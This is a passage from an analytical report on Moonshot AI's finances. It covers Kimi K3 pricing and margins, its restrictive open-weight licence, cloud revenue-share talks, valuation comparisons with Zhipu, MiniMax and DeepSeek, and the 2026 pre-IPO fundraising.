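Outside engineers also do some of Moonshot's work. K3 runs on vLLM and SGLang, two free programs for serving models, and the cloud company DigitalOcean chose its own chips and tuned its own software for K3. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports Moonshot's broader stated aims of speeding up the adoption of advanced AI and promoting research.

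It is harder to show that free users later become paying customers. Moonshot's sales grew after each open release, but the models were also getting better. K3's first burst of sales came before anyone could download the model, so the weights themselves can't have caused that burst, though the reputation of earlier open models may have helped. Moonshot was the only seller of K3 for 11 days before publishing the weights, and it planned a 12-day gap for K3.1 Pro. A short exclusive period lets the company collect the launch-week revenue and still get the publicity of an open release.

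Alibaba has tried a different compromise, offering its most advanced Qwen model only on its own cloud. Moonshot would gain less from exclusivity because it has no cloud business to promote and too few chips to meet demand alone.

### What K3 costs beside other models

Moonshot charged the same for K3 as Anthropic had charged for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model. This was a big change from the previous autumn, when Moonshot told developers it was cutting the price of its fast K2 models by half for new input and by a fifth for output.

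| Model and date of price | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo, November 2025 | $1.15 | $8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | $3 | $15 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | $3 | $15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | $2 | $10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro Highspeed, October 2026 | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026 | $4 | $20 |

K3 was still cheaper than the two models that beat it in July. Tom's Hardware gives input prices of $10 for Claude Fable 5 and $5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, Franzen put K3.1 Pro's prices alongside those of Anthropic's Sonnet, so Sonnet had probably become cheaper too, and Moonshot may have been lowering its prices as the market's fell.

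Chinese competitors charge much less than Moonshot. In *Moonshot AI's IPO needs a new story after Kimi K3*, Cheng reports that the official version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in August, scored lower than K3 but cost less than a tenth as much per task. K3 cost $0.94 per task in July, so V4 Pro cost less than about 9 cents. Cost per task is a better comparison than price per token because one model may need several times as many tokens as another for the same job.

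### Revenue and computing cost per million tokens

The example of a coding agent shows how these prices might turn into profit. Moonshot publishes its prices but not its running costs, so the costs here are illustrative. A coding agent repeatedly sends the same files to the model, and Tom's Hardware reports that about 90% of K3's input in coding work qualifies for the discount on repeated input.

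| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens that are input | 90% | Assumption |
| Share of input at the discounted price | 90% | Tom's Hardware |
| Price of new input, repeated input and output | $3, $0.30 and $15 | Kimi's price list |
| Size of the cluster | 64 chips | Moonshot's recommended minimum |
| Rent for one chip | $3 an hour | Assumption |
| Tokens processed at full load | 240 million an hour | Assumption |

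Of every million tokens, 810,000 are repeated input and bring in $0.24, 90,000 are new input and bring in $0.27, and 100,000 are output and bring in $1.50. Output therefore brings in three quarters of the total, which is about $2.01 excluding the small separate charge for storing text.

The cluster costs $192 an hour. At full load, that comes to $0.80 per million tokens, which leaves Moonshot a gross profit of $1.21, or 60% of revenue, to pay for staff and research. The assumption about speed matters most, because if better software doubled the number of tokens per hour, the cost per token would halve.

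Moonshot pays rent on the chips whether or not customers use them. The next table shows how the result changes with the share of capacity in use, assuming that K3.1 Pro costs the same to run as K3.

| Capacity in use | Cost per million tokens | Gross profit on K3 | Gross profit on K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.80 | $1.21 | $0.54 |
| 80% | $1.00 | $1.01 | $0.34 |
| 50% | $1.60 | $0.41 | −$0.26 |
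| 25% | $3.20 | −$1.19 | −$1.86 |

On these figures, K3 breaks even when 40% of its capacity is in use. K3.1 Pro breaks even at about 60%, because Moonshot cut the price by a third. When 80% of capacity is in use, that price cut reduces gross profit by two thirds.

Discounts make sense when a developer has spare capacity. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* lists K3 at 60% of the normal price for batch jobs, which are large tasks that can wait until chips are free. If the cluster is half full and earning about $50 an hour after rent, batch jobs that fill another quarter of its capacity would add about $72 an hour at almost no extra cost, more than doubling the profit. In a full cluster, the same jobs would displace customers who pay full price.

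Moonshot's cost per token is lowest when its cluster is full, but it then has to turn customers away, as it did when it paused subscriptions in July. CnTechPost reported that Moonshot had already tightened API customers' per-minute token limits after K2.5 came out. If extra chips cost $6 an hour instead of $3, the gross profit on each extra million tokens would fall from $1.21 to $0.41, even with every chip busy. Moonshot might still accept the lower profit to keep a customer, but it could make more by letting another company supply the chips.

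### The K3 licence

The licence Kimi published with the weights lets anyone use, change, copy and sell K3 without charge, subject to several conditions. The main one applies to companies with a "Model as a Service" business, which sell access to a model in a way that gives the customer meaningful control over it, for instance through an API. If such a company and its affiliates have revenue of more than $20 million "in total over any consecutive 12 months", it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

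The $20 million threshold applies to all of the company's revenue, not only its sales of K3. A large cloud company would therefore need an agreement before selling any access to K3. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and expects it to apply to almost every cloud platform that resells models. The condition also covers modified versions, so a host can't avoid it by retraining K3 slightly and renaming it.

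Many commercial users still pay nothing. A bank of any size can run K3 for its own staff. A software company can build K3 into one feature of its product, provided it doesn't also run a Model as a Service business above the threshold. Services that only pass requests to another company's servers don't count as hosts. Very large products must still display the model's name, as under K2's licence.

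K3's licence clearly departs from open-source licensing. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition, requires that anyone may sell the software, for any purpose, without paying a royalty. The MIT licence, on which Moonshot based K2's, requires only that users keep the copyright notice. K2's display rule inconvenienced a few very large companies, but K3's licence gives Moonshot a veto over the companies most likely to compete with it. Willison notes that Moonshot has dropped the "modified MIT" label and consistently calls K3 "open weight", which is accurate.

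K3 remains far more open than Claude or GPT. Researchers can study and modify it, and a customer who dislikes Moonshot's prices or fears losing access can run it elsewhere. But price competition between hosts will probably be weaker than it was for K2. When the weights came out, Willison found seven providers offering K3 on OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's prices. The hosts' agreements with Moonshot may have left little room for discounts, though some hosts may have just copied the list price on the first day.

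Moonshot's licence lets it collect money from American hosts, but requiring contracts also carries a political risk, as Interconnected points out. It is unclear whether American courts would let the government stop a company from downloading free weights, which may count as information. The government could much more easily prohibit a contract with Moonshot, which is plainly a business transaction, and cut off that income.

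### The talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google

On 26 August, Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the talks, that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds. The talks were at an early stage and might not lead to an agreement. The three companies declined to comment, and Moonshot didn't respond.

One source said the two sides had not yet agreed on how to divide the revenue, who would have access to data, or how to audit the number of tokens sold. The cloud company runs the machines and counts the tokens, so without an audit Moonshot would have to trust its partner's figures.

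China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reported on 3 September that the discussions were still going on. No signed deal with any of the three has been reported since, and Sacra still describes the 30% as a negotiating position. Moonshot has signed deals with smaller companies. Reuters' sources mentioned agreements with some smaller cloud platforms, and the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International said in July that it had a revenue-sharing agreement, without giving the percentage. Together AI, an American host, announced a partnership with Moonshot in late July and promised to carry its future open models too.

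Microsoft's customers can already buy K3 on the company's Foundry platform through Fireworks AI, which supplies the computing (TechNode, 30 July 2026). Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K3* page labels the service a "Non-Microsoft Product". Microsoft may not need its own agreement, because the licence exempts relaying requests and any use through a host that Moonshot has certified. What Fireworks pays, if anything, is unknown.

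Amazon has offered K2.5 on its Bedrock service since February, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). The older licence let Amazon host the model without making a deal with Moonshot or paying it, so a 30% share would be a large cost for a newer version. Moonshot plans to stop selling all its K2 models by the end of December, but it can't make Amazon stop. Amazon can also offer DeepSeek's models, which gives it another reason to resist a high percentage.

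The worked example suggests why the deal would still suit Moonshot. If a cloud company sold K3 at list price, a 30% share would give Moonshot about $0.60 per million tokens without Moonshot supplying any chips. Moonshot earns more than that from its own service only when at least 57% of its capacity is in use. With 80% of capacity in use, the cloud company would keep about $0.41 per million tokens after paying Moonshot and covering computing costs. Without the fee, the cloud company could cut its price by 30% and make the same profit, so the licence also protects Moonshot from being undercut.

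The amounts could become significant only with very large sales. If the three clouds sold $500 million of K3 a year between them, Moonshot would receive at most $150 million. They would have to sell $3.3 billion a year for Moonshot's share to match the $1 billion of ARR it reported for August.

### Moonshot's cash and bills

Moonshot hasn't published its profits or losses, and no outside report gives its bank balance after December 2025, when it had more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion). Cheng counts about $3 billion in new money from January to May, and the July round added $3.5 billion. With the December balance, that makes nearly $8 billion, or closer to $9 billion on LatePost's higher count of the early rounds. These totals don't subtract what Moonshot spent over the period.

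Moonshot's largest known computing commitment is access through Alibaba to the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia GPUs. At the $3 an hour assumed above, renting that many for a year would cost about $525 million. Its roughly 300 employees would add $90 million, assuming they cost an average of $300,000 each. Yang told an interviewer that he preferred to keep a high ratio of chips to people.

Those chips may no longer be enough. In the worked example, with 80% of capacity in use, computing costs about half of revenue. If that ratio held for all of Moonshot's sales, serving customers at $1 billion a year would require about 19,000 chips, leaving almost none for research. Moonshot probably serves customers more efficiently than the example assumes, rents chips elsewhere, or both. Either way, it would need many more chips to double its sales and train a larger model at the same time.

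In January Zhang Yutong, Moonshot's president, said the company used only 1% of the resources of the top American laboratories, according to a headline in DoNews' *Kimi*. Cheng cites Stanford University's estimate that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing services in 2025, 1% of which is $163 million. If Zhang meant computing, Moonshot's bill has probably grown severalfold since then.

Moonshot is well funded for its present size but not for its goal of overtaking Anthropic, which explains why commentators can disagree about whether it needs money. Cheng writes that it "is not short of cash", while Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributes the company's listing plans partly to a need for cash. At Moonshot's estimated costs of about $615 million a year, $8 billion would last 13 years. At the $19 billion that Anthropic expected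 to spend on computing in 2026, it would last five months.

### How much of the loss comes from open weights

Dina wrote in July that Moonshot was raising money "even as open-weight AI loses money". That is true of the companies that have published accounts, but it doesn't show that open weights cause the losses. OpenAI keeps its best models closed and still planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) reports that Zhipu lost 4.72 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million, mainly because of research and development. MiniMax made a gross profit of about 25% of revenue before research costs.

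By the same rough figures, Moonshot had revenue of perhaps $75 million in the first half of 2026. If it had the Alibaba chips throughout, it spent about $310 million on computing and staff, and lost around $235 million. Suppose other hosts sold as much use of its models as Moonshot did, and all of those customers would have come to Moonshot if the weights had been closed. At a gross margin of 50%, the extra sales would have reduced the loss by about $38 million, or a sixth.

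That estimate overstates what open weights cost Moonshot in one respect, because many of those customers would have chosen another cheap model or refused to buy from a Chinese company. It may also leave out some lost revenue, because competition from other hosts could have kept Moonshot's own prices down. If closed weights had let it charge twice as much without losing sales, it would have gained another $75 million. But DeepSeek and Zhipu would still have been giving away similar models, so closing its weights wouldn't have protected Moonshot from that competition.

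Research costs were the main reason for any loss in early 2026. Open weights could become more expensive as demand grows, because Moonshot would lose more revenue to other hosts, while the cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people use it. If Moonshot reached its target of $2 billion in annual recurring revenue and other hosts sold the same amount, those hosts' sales would yield $1 billion a year at a 50% margin. A 30% share of the hosts' revenue would bring Moonshot $600 million. It would earn more with closed weights only if it won more than 60% of those hosts' customers and had enough chips to serve them.

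## Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek as comparisons

In early June 2026, Moonshot's $30 billion price looked low beside Zhipu, which the Hong Kong stock market valued at about $80 billion, and DeepSeek, which was seeking a valuation of at least $50 billion. It looked high beside MiniMax, which had more revenue than Moonshot but was worth about $20 billion. Zhipu was the closest match, and $30 billion looked cheap to anyone who trusted its rising share price. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax then fell substantially.

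### Zhipu

Zhipu listed on 8 January and raised HK$5.0 billion ($640 million), according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, issued under its former registered name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. Dividing that sum by the number of new shares gives a price of about HK$116.20, which valued the company at about $6.6 billion. The day after the listing, an analyst on the research site Smartkarma called the debut lukewarm and thought the shares were close to fair value at 37.8 times forecast sales for 2027. That multiple implies forecast 2027 sales of roughly $200 million or less. Zhipu took in $142 million in the first half of 2026 alone, so part of the later rise in its shares came from sales far above expectations.

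Сизов reports that Zhipu was worth $80 billion on 8 June. Two weeks later, its market value passed HK$1 trillion ($128 billion). *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026) links the rise to Zhipu's new model, which ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on a list for front-end web development. *Zhipu said to weigh multibillion-dollar share sale in Hong Kong* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the shares had gained 2,000% by 24 June. *Zhipu share sale* (Dina, 2026) adds that Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 had left a gap that helped Zhipu raise money.

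Zhipu used its high share price to raise more money. Cao (2026), in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*, reported on 9 July that the company was seeking HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion). Zhipu completed the sale four days later at HK$1,588 a share, which valued it at about $94 billion. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) reported that the shares were down to HK$1,230 on 1 September. That price valued the company at about $73 billion. China Money Network gave a valuation of $66 billion two days later.

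They probably fell further in the autumn. Z.AI's *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), a monthly return to the exchange, lists about $3 billion of bonds that holders can convert into shares at HK$892.50. Zhipu seems to have sold these bonds in September or October. Companies normally set the conversion price above the market price, so Zhipu was probably worth less than $55 billion at the time.

In 2025, Zhipu had revenue of 724 million yuan (about $103 million) and a gross margin of 41.0%. It spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and development and made an operating loss of 3.79 billion yuan. Its net loss was larger, at 4.72 billion yuan, almost entirely because of a 937 million yuan charge on financial instruments held by its investors.

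This charge has little to do with how the business is performing. Investors in a private company often have the right to sell their shares back to it under certain conditions, and accountants then treat the shares as a debt. If that debt grows, the company records a loss, although it pays nobody. When the company lists, these shares become ordinary shares and the losses stop. Zhipu's charge for the first half of 2026 was only 22 million yuan, all from the days before it listed.

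Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows revenue of 954 million yuan, five times as much as a year earlier. The API brought in 86.5% of it, up from 26.3% in 2025, when Zhipu earned most of its money by installing models on customers' machines. The change made Zhipu much more like Moonshot, but it reduced the gross margin to 26.4%, because the API's margin was only 24.6%.

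The worked example for K3 gave a gross margin of about 50% with 80% of capacity in use, twice what Zhipu actually earned on a similar service. Zhipu had doubled its average API price since the start of the year and ran its models on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips. Moonshot charges more per token, but its real margin could easily be lower than in the example.

Zhipu had also caught up with K3 by the end of August. In its filing, Zhipu cites a score of 60 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index for the GLM series, at about $0.20 per task. K3 had scored 57 in July and cost $0.94 per task. Unless Artificial Analysis changed the index in between, Moonshot's lead over Zhipu lasted six weeks at most.

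### MiniMax

MiniMax listed on 9 January at HK$165 a share. It was worth roughly $30 billion in mid-February and $20 billion by 8 June. On 14 July it sold new shares at HK$268, which valued it at about $12 billion.

On 23 November MiniMax's shares fell to their lowest price since the listing and then traded at HK$97.40, according to 东方财富网's *MINIMAX-W(00100)早盘跌超7%* (2026). At that price the company was worth $4.4 billion, based on the share count in its *截至二零二六年十月三十一日止月份之股份发行人的证券变动月报表* (2026). MiniMax released a new model, M4, on 3 December, and the shares rose by as much as 48% the next day, as 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026) reports. On 7 December they stood at HK$175.20, which valued the company at HK$61.8 billion ($7.9 billion), according to 伊's *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%* (2026).

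MiniMax's M4 competes directly with Moonshot's models. It has 2.74 trillion parameters, nearly as many as K3, and MiniMax plans to publish the weights. *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (张, 2026) lists overseas prices of $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens, less than half what Moonshot charged for K3.1 Pro in October.

MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows revenue of $79.0 million and a net loss of $1.87 billion. Most of the loss is an accounting effect. MiniMax recorded its investors' preferred shares as a liability at their estimated market value, so its reported loss grew as the company became more valuable before its listing. Excluding that effect, share-based pay and listing costs, the loss was $251 million. The liability was $3.6 billion at the end of 2025 and disappeared when MiniMax listed.

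Moonshot may well report a loss of this kind in its prospectus. Its valuation rose by about $30 billion between December and July, and if its investors hold similar preferred shares, the charge for 2026 could be many times its revenue. The operating loss would show much better how fast it was spending money.

MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports a gross margin of 17.9% for the first half of 2026, up from 12.1% a year earlier. That is well below the 25.4% that CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026) gives for 2025 as a whole.

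| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Revenue growth on a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Operating loss | $319 million | $326 million |
| Accounting loss on investors' instruments | $3 million | $31 million |
| Net loss | $308 million | $358 million |

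The dollar figures for Zhipu use the exchange rate in its filing. Its net loss is smaller than its operating loss because of profits at companies it partly owns. MiniMax's accounting loss also covers convertible bonds. Its operating loss here is its net loss before the accounting loss and finance costs.

MiniMax resembles Moonshot less closely than Zhipu does. It earned 37% of its revenue from its own apps, such as the video generator Hailuo AI, and 63% from its developer platform and other business services. It is a closer match than Zhipu in where its revenue comes from. About 61% came from outside mainland China, and Moonshot had also been earning more abroad than at home since February.

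### DeepSeek

DeepSeek took no part in the January listings and first sought outside money in 2026. On 8 June, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek wanted a valuation of about $50 billion, while Dina reported $59 billion. Neither explained the difference, but $59 billion was about 400 billion yuan at the time, so the higher figure may be a conversion of a round number in yuan.

In early September, China Money Network reported a value of about $74 billion, which also comes to about 500 billion yuan. It is unclear which round produced it. *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* reports that in July DeepSeek was already seeking a second round and planning a 2027 listing.

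DeepSeek has published no accounts, and the Bloomberg reports on its fundraising give no sales figure, so nobody can calculate a revenue multiple for it. Its prices suggest that revenue was not its main aim. At V4 Pro's August price, DeepSeek would have to sell more than ten times as many tasks to earn as much as Moonshot did with K3.

Investors could still compare the two companies' models. In May, Moonshot's best model had the same Intelligence Index score as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, yet in June Moonshot sought only 50% to 60% of DeepSeek's valuation. DeepSeek was much better known, but on model quality alone Moonshot looked cheap. This is fairly weak evidence, because DeepSeek's June valuation was also only an asking price. DeepSeek's investors had probably looked at Zhipu's shares as well, so the comparisons with Zhipu and DeepSeek were not independent.

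### Whether $30 billion was cheap or dear

The listed companies published actual revenue, not ARR, so their yearly figures in the table are twice their revenue for the first half of 2026. Moonshot's revenue and loss are the earlier rough estimates based on its ARR, chips and staff.

| | Value in early June 2026 | Yearly revenue | Revenue multiple | Operating loss, first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
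| Zhipu | $80 billion | $284 million | 280 | $319 million |
| MiniMax | $20 billion | $233 million | 86 | $326 million |
| DeepSeek | $50–59 billion, sought | Not published | Unknown | Not published |
| Moonshot | $30 billion pre-money, sought | About $150 million | 200 | About $235 million |
| Moonshot, on June ARR | $30 billion pre-money, sought | $300 million | 100 | About $235 million |

On the same basis, Moonshot's multiple was lower than Zhipu's and more than twice MiniMax's. Much of the gap between Moonshot's 100 times ARR and Zhipu's 280 times revenue comes from using two different measures. Using revenue for the past twelve months, Moonshot's multiple rises to about 380, slightly above Zhipu's at about 360, because Moonshot had sold so little in late 2025.

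Moonshot was probably still cheaper than Zhipu relative to sales in early June, although Bloomberg described Zhipu in July as on track for $1 billion of annual sales. At that rate, Zhipu's multiple in early June would have been 80, below Moonshot's 100 on ARR. But its sales rate then was probably a good deal lower, since $1 billion a year is about $83 million a month and Zhipu's revenue for all six months to June was $142 million.

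The filings also suggest that Moonshot's loss may be larger than the estimate in the table. Zhipu and MiniMax each spent a total of about $450 million or slightly more in the half-year, while the estimate for Moonshot assumes about $310 million. Moonshot had about 300 employees, compared with 981 at Zhipu and 568 at MiniMax, but staff are a small part of the cost of developing models. If Moonshot spent as much as its rivals, its loss was about $375 million.

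Moonshot's $30 billion valuation looked cheap compared with Zhipu's and expensive compared with MiniMax's. Zhipu was the better comparison because it sold mainly to developers, as Moonshot did, and its revenue was growing faster than MiniMax's. But Zhipu's market value had risen to twelve times its IPO level in five months, so investors who relied on the comparison also had to believe that the Hong Kong market had valued Zhipu correctly.

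### How a listed price raises a private one

An investor who plans to sell after a listing cares most about what the stock market will pay, and the easiest way to estimate that is from the prices of similar listed companies. Applying Zhipu's June revenue multiple of 280 to Moonshot's yearly revenue of $150 million gives a value of about $42 billion. An investor who wanted a 40% gain for the risk and the wait could then buy in at a $30 billion valuation. The actual investors may not have calculated it this way, but the example shows how a private company's valuation can follow a listed company's without any new information about the private company.

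The implied valuation depends heavily on the company chosen for comparison. At MiniMax's multiple, Moonshot would have been worth $13 billion. At Zhipu's multiple two weeks later, after Zhipu's value reached $128 billion, it would have been worth $68 billion, though Moonshot's sales barely changed in those two weeks.

Private valuations also follow rises in rivals' market values more readily than falls. In February the market valued both Zhipu and MiniMax at roughly $30 billion. By June Zhipu had gained $50 billion, MiniMax had lost $10 billion, and Moonshot's asking price had tripled. A company raising money can choose the more flattering comparison. If all its rivals are falling, it can wait, and the press will keep citing its last valuation.

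### Few shares and excited buyers

Li (2026), in *Z.ai's HK$1tn rally tests China AI boom*, raised the main objection to using Zhipu's price as a comparison, asking whether the company's value reflected a real change in technology or a "thin-float capital-market fever". A company's float is the shares that people can freely trade. When it is small, relatively few keen buyers can push the price up a long way.

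Suppose a company has 100 million shares but only 10 million trade freely. Small investors, excited by a new model, want 12 million. The price must rise until some of them give up or some owners of the tradable shares sell. The holders of the other 90 million might sell at half that price, but they are not allowed to. The company's market value still counts all 100 million shares at the price the small investors paid.

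Zhipu was in a similar position in June. It had sold about 43 million shares in its IPO, slightly under 10% of the company, and a six-month lock-up prevented some holders from selling until 8 July. Even at the end of November, 46% of its shares were not listed.

Index funds, like small investors, may ignore the price. MiniMax joined the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index on 7 December, so funds that copy the index had to buy its shares however expensive they were. By about midday, traders had exchanged shares worth HK$4.1 billion, which was more than 8% of the value of all MiniMax's listed shares and more than long-term owners trade in a morning.

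The prices also move too fast to be a precise guide to Moonshot's value. Zhipu's shares fell by more than 11% on 25 November, rose by more than 12% the next day and gained more than 20% the day after, according to headlines collected by 证券时报's *港股智谱涨超12%*. An investor valuing Moonshot by Zhipu's multiple would have reached a figure about a third higher on 27 November than on 25 November.

Still, a thin float cannot explain all of Zhipu's value. In the July placing, just after the lock-up ended, buyers paid $4 billion for shares at a price that valued the company at $94 billion. That was more than Moonshot raised in its round, at three times Moonshot's valuation. The objection about a thin float also applies to Moonshot, whose $35 billion valuation came from selling a tenth of the company. Moonshot's investors had probably studied its finances more closely than the average buyer of Zhipu's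 shares had studied Zhipu's, though many of them had also studied Zhipu's share price.

Buyers in Zhipu's placing had lost 23% by 1 September, and buyers in MiniMax's had lost 64% by 23 November, before the December rally recovered some of it. Competition was one likely reason. Mo and Baptista reported for Reuters on 31 August that Zhipu's rivals, including Moonshot, were cutting prices and racing to release new models.

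Moonshot's June investors had more protection because its sales grew so quickly afterwards. In December, MiniMax was worth about 34 times the yearly revenue calculated for it in the table. Applying the same multiple to the $1 billion of ARR that Moonshot reported for August gives $34 billion, close to the $35 billion valuation at which the round closed. This comparison favors Moonshot, because it applies a revenue multiple to ARR and because MiniMax's sales have probably grown since June. On Moonshot's June ARR of $300 million, the multiple would have given only about $10 billion.

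## The $50 billion round and the planned Hong Kong listing

Moonshot started planning a round at a $50 billion pre-money valuation before it had closed the one at $31.5 billion. It opened the new round in August 2026 and had probably closed it by early October, but the amount and the investors are still unknown. The company intended this to be its last private round before listing in Hong Kong. To win Beijing's approval for the listing, it had to move its investors from a Cayman Islands company into a Chinese one, and it was still finishing that work in mid-November.

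### Two raises in one summer

The first reports of another round appeared on 21 and 22 July. Bloomberg's sources said Moonshot would begin talks in August on a final private round at a pre-money valuation of up to $50 billion, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly plans final pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026). Jiang had a source who also said talks would start in August, but at that stage the $50 billion figure came only from Bloomberg's sources.

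Moonshot was already approaching investors when the July round closed at $35 billion. Wallstreetcn's *Excess Financing of $3.5 Billion* (2026) and KrASIA both give the target as $50 billion, while Bloomberg says "up to" $50 billion. On 5 August TechNode relayed a Chinese newspaper's report that the round had opened and that institutions were registering the amounts they meant to invest. Such registrations are usually not binding.

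Moonshot told the investors who had confirmed their interest that the final closing would be on 27 August, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets August 27 closing for pre-IPO round*. It seems to have missed that date, since China Money Network still described the round as ongoing on 3 September.

On 7 October, *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) reported that a recent private round had valued the company at around $50 billion. Sacra also dates the close to October. Neither source gives the amount raised or names an investor, and both may be relying on the same original report. The evidence is much weaker than for the July close, when several people gave Bloomberg both the valuation and the amount. Still, Moonshot had been collecting commitments for two months by October, so it probably closed the round at about that valuation.

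### The step-up from July

A pre-money valuation of $50 billion is about 1.43 times July's post-money valuation of $35 billion. At that valuation, the shares that investors bought for $3.5 billion in July would have been worth $5 billion roughly ten weeks later.

The share price rose by at most 43%. Kitson's comparison suggests a 59% rise because it measures the $50 billion valuation against July's pre-money valuation of $31.5 billion.

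It was less than that if the $50 billion reported in October includes the new money. All the reports from July to September that specify a basis call the valuation pre-money, but Kitson and Sacra don't specify one. The table shows the difference this makes for three possible amounts raised. The largest is what Moonshot would have raised by again selling a tenth of the company, as it did in May and July.

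| New money (assumed) | Stake sold if $50 billion is pre-money | Step-up if pre-money | Stake sold if $50 billion is post-money | Step-up if post-money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 3.8% | 1.43 | 4% | 1.37 |
| $3.5 billion | 6.5% | 1.43 | 7% | 1.33 |
| $5.6 billion | 10% | 1.43 | 11.2% | 1.27 |

A share bought in December 2025 had risen to between 7.4 and 8.7 times its price, taking the $50 billion as pre-money.

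Moonshot had also become much more expensive relative to Zhipu, its closest listed rival. The $30 billion valuation it sought in June was 38% of Zhipu's market value. By early September, Zhipu's value had fallen to $66 billion, and Moonshot's $50 billion valuation was 76% of that. Moonshot's sales had grown quickly in between, which justifies some of the change. But the argument that Moonshot was cheap compared with Zhipu, which was strong in June, had mostly disappeared by the time investors paid for this round.

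### What a pre-IPO round does

Moonshot had good reasons to raise money privately before listing rather than wait for the stock market. A private round brings in cash even if the listing slips, as regulators or share prices can delay it for months. It also gives the banks a recent price to cite when they ask new investors to pay more. And the company can choose its new shareholders, which it can do only to a limited extent once its shares trade.

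The main attraction for buyers is getting a large block of shares at a known price. In a popular IPO, investors often receive only a fraction of the shares they order. KrASIA reports that investors in Moonshot's round wanted to own shares before the listing and be able to sell them more easily afterwards.

Investors who bought in October 2026 may have to wait a long time to sell. Chinese company law bars holders of shares issued before a listing from selling them for a year after trading begins. Zhipu's remaining lock-up is consistent with this, since it ends in January 2027, a year after the company listed. If Moonshot lists in February 2027 as a Chinese company, the October investors can sell in February 2028 at the earliest. To earn 20% a year over those 16 months, they would need the share price to rise by about 28%.

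The last private investors also have the least protection against a fall in the share price. If Moonshot's shares dropped 30% from the $50 billion price, July's investors would break even and the newest ones would lose 30% of their money. MiniMax's shares fell 41% below their IPO price within eleven months of listing.

Investors can ask for special rights to offset this risk, such as a refund if the company fails to list by a certain date. Nobody has reported whether Moonshot's investors got any. Investors in the same round can get very different terms at the same valuation, as happened in DeepSeek's June round. *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026) reports that commercial investors including Tencent accepted a five-year lock-up and no voting rights. The state's National AI Industry Investment Fund, which was also reportedly a lead investor in Moonshot's July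 round, got voting rights and no lock-up.

### Need for cash, or demand for shares

Ruberry thinks Moonshot plans to list because it needs cash, and that need could also explain its two private rounds in one summer. But Moonshot had taken in nearly $8 billion by the end of July, which was ample for its present size, even if not enough for its goal of overtaking Anthropic.

The price is good evidence of demand. Investors who think a company is desperate push the valuation down, and Moonshot asked for 43% more per share within weeks of its last sale. The source TechNode quoted in August said interest had intensified after K3's launch.

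That demand had limits, though. Moonshot's ARR more than tripled between June and August, yet the price stayed at $50 billion, and the round apparently closed more than a month late. If investors had been competing hard for the shares, Moonshot could have raised the price or at least finished on time. Falling share prices at Zhipu and MiniMax may have made buyers more cautious, and some may have wanted to wait for the result of the Chinese data-security investigations.

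Moonshot may also have been selling shares early because it expected conditions to get worse. KrASIA suggests several reasons for the hurry, including a possible wave of selling when Zhipu's lock-up ends and the risk that more AI listings would lower the multiples investors pay. K3's lead over other open-weight models was also unlikely to last. If Moonshot expected these changes, it had good reason to raise money in August whether or not it needed it.

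DeepSeek's case supports this reading. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, runs a hedge fund that could have paid for years of research, but DeepSeek still raised $7.4 billion in June. Gordon cites reports that it raised the money partly to keep staff, because rivals were offering its researchers stock options at high valuations. Moonshot was trying to keep its staff from taking similar offers in the spring, and a recent price of $50 billion makes its options easier to value and more attractive.

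On balance, the repeated raising seems to reflect large ambitions and a favourable market more than any shortage of money.

### The Cayman company and the contracts

In a typical red-chip structure, investors buy shares in a holding company registered in a place like the Cayman Islands. That company owns a subsidiary in Hong Kong, which owns another in mainland China. Foreign venture funds like this structure because they can invest in dollars, use familiar legal terms and sell their shares without moving money through China's currency controls.

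China restricts foreign ownership in some industries, including parts of the internet business. Companies in those industries often add a variable interest entity (VIE), a Chinese company that the group controls by contract. Its registered owners, often the founders, sign agreements that pass its profits and their voting power to the group's mainland subsidiary. Overseas investors then have a claim on the business without owning its shares, so their investment depends on the contracts remaining enforceable.

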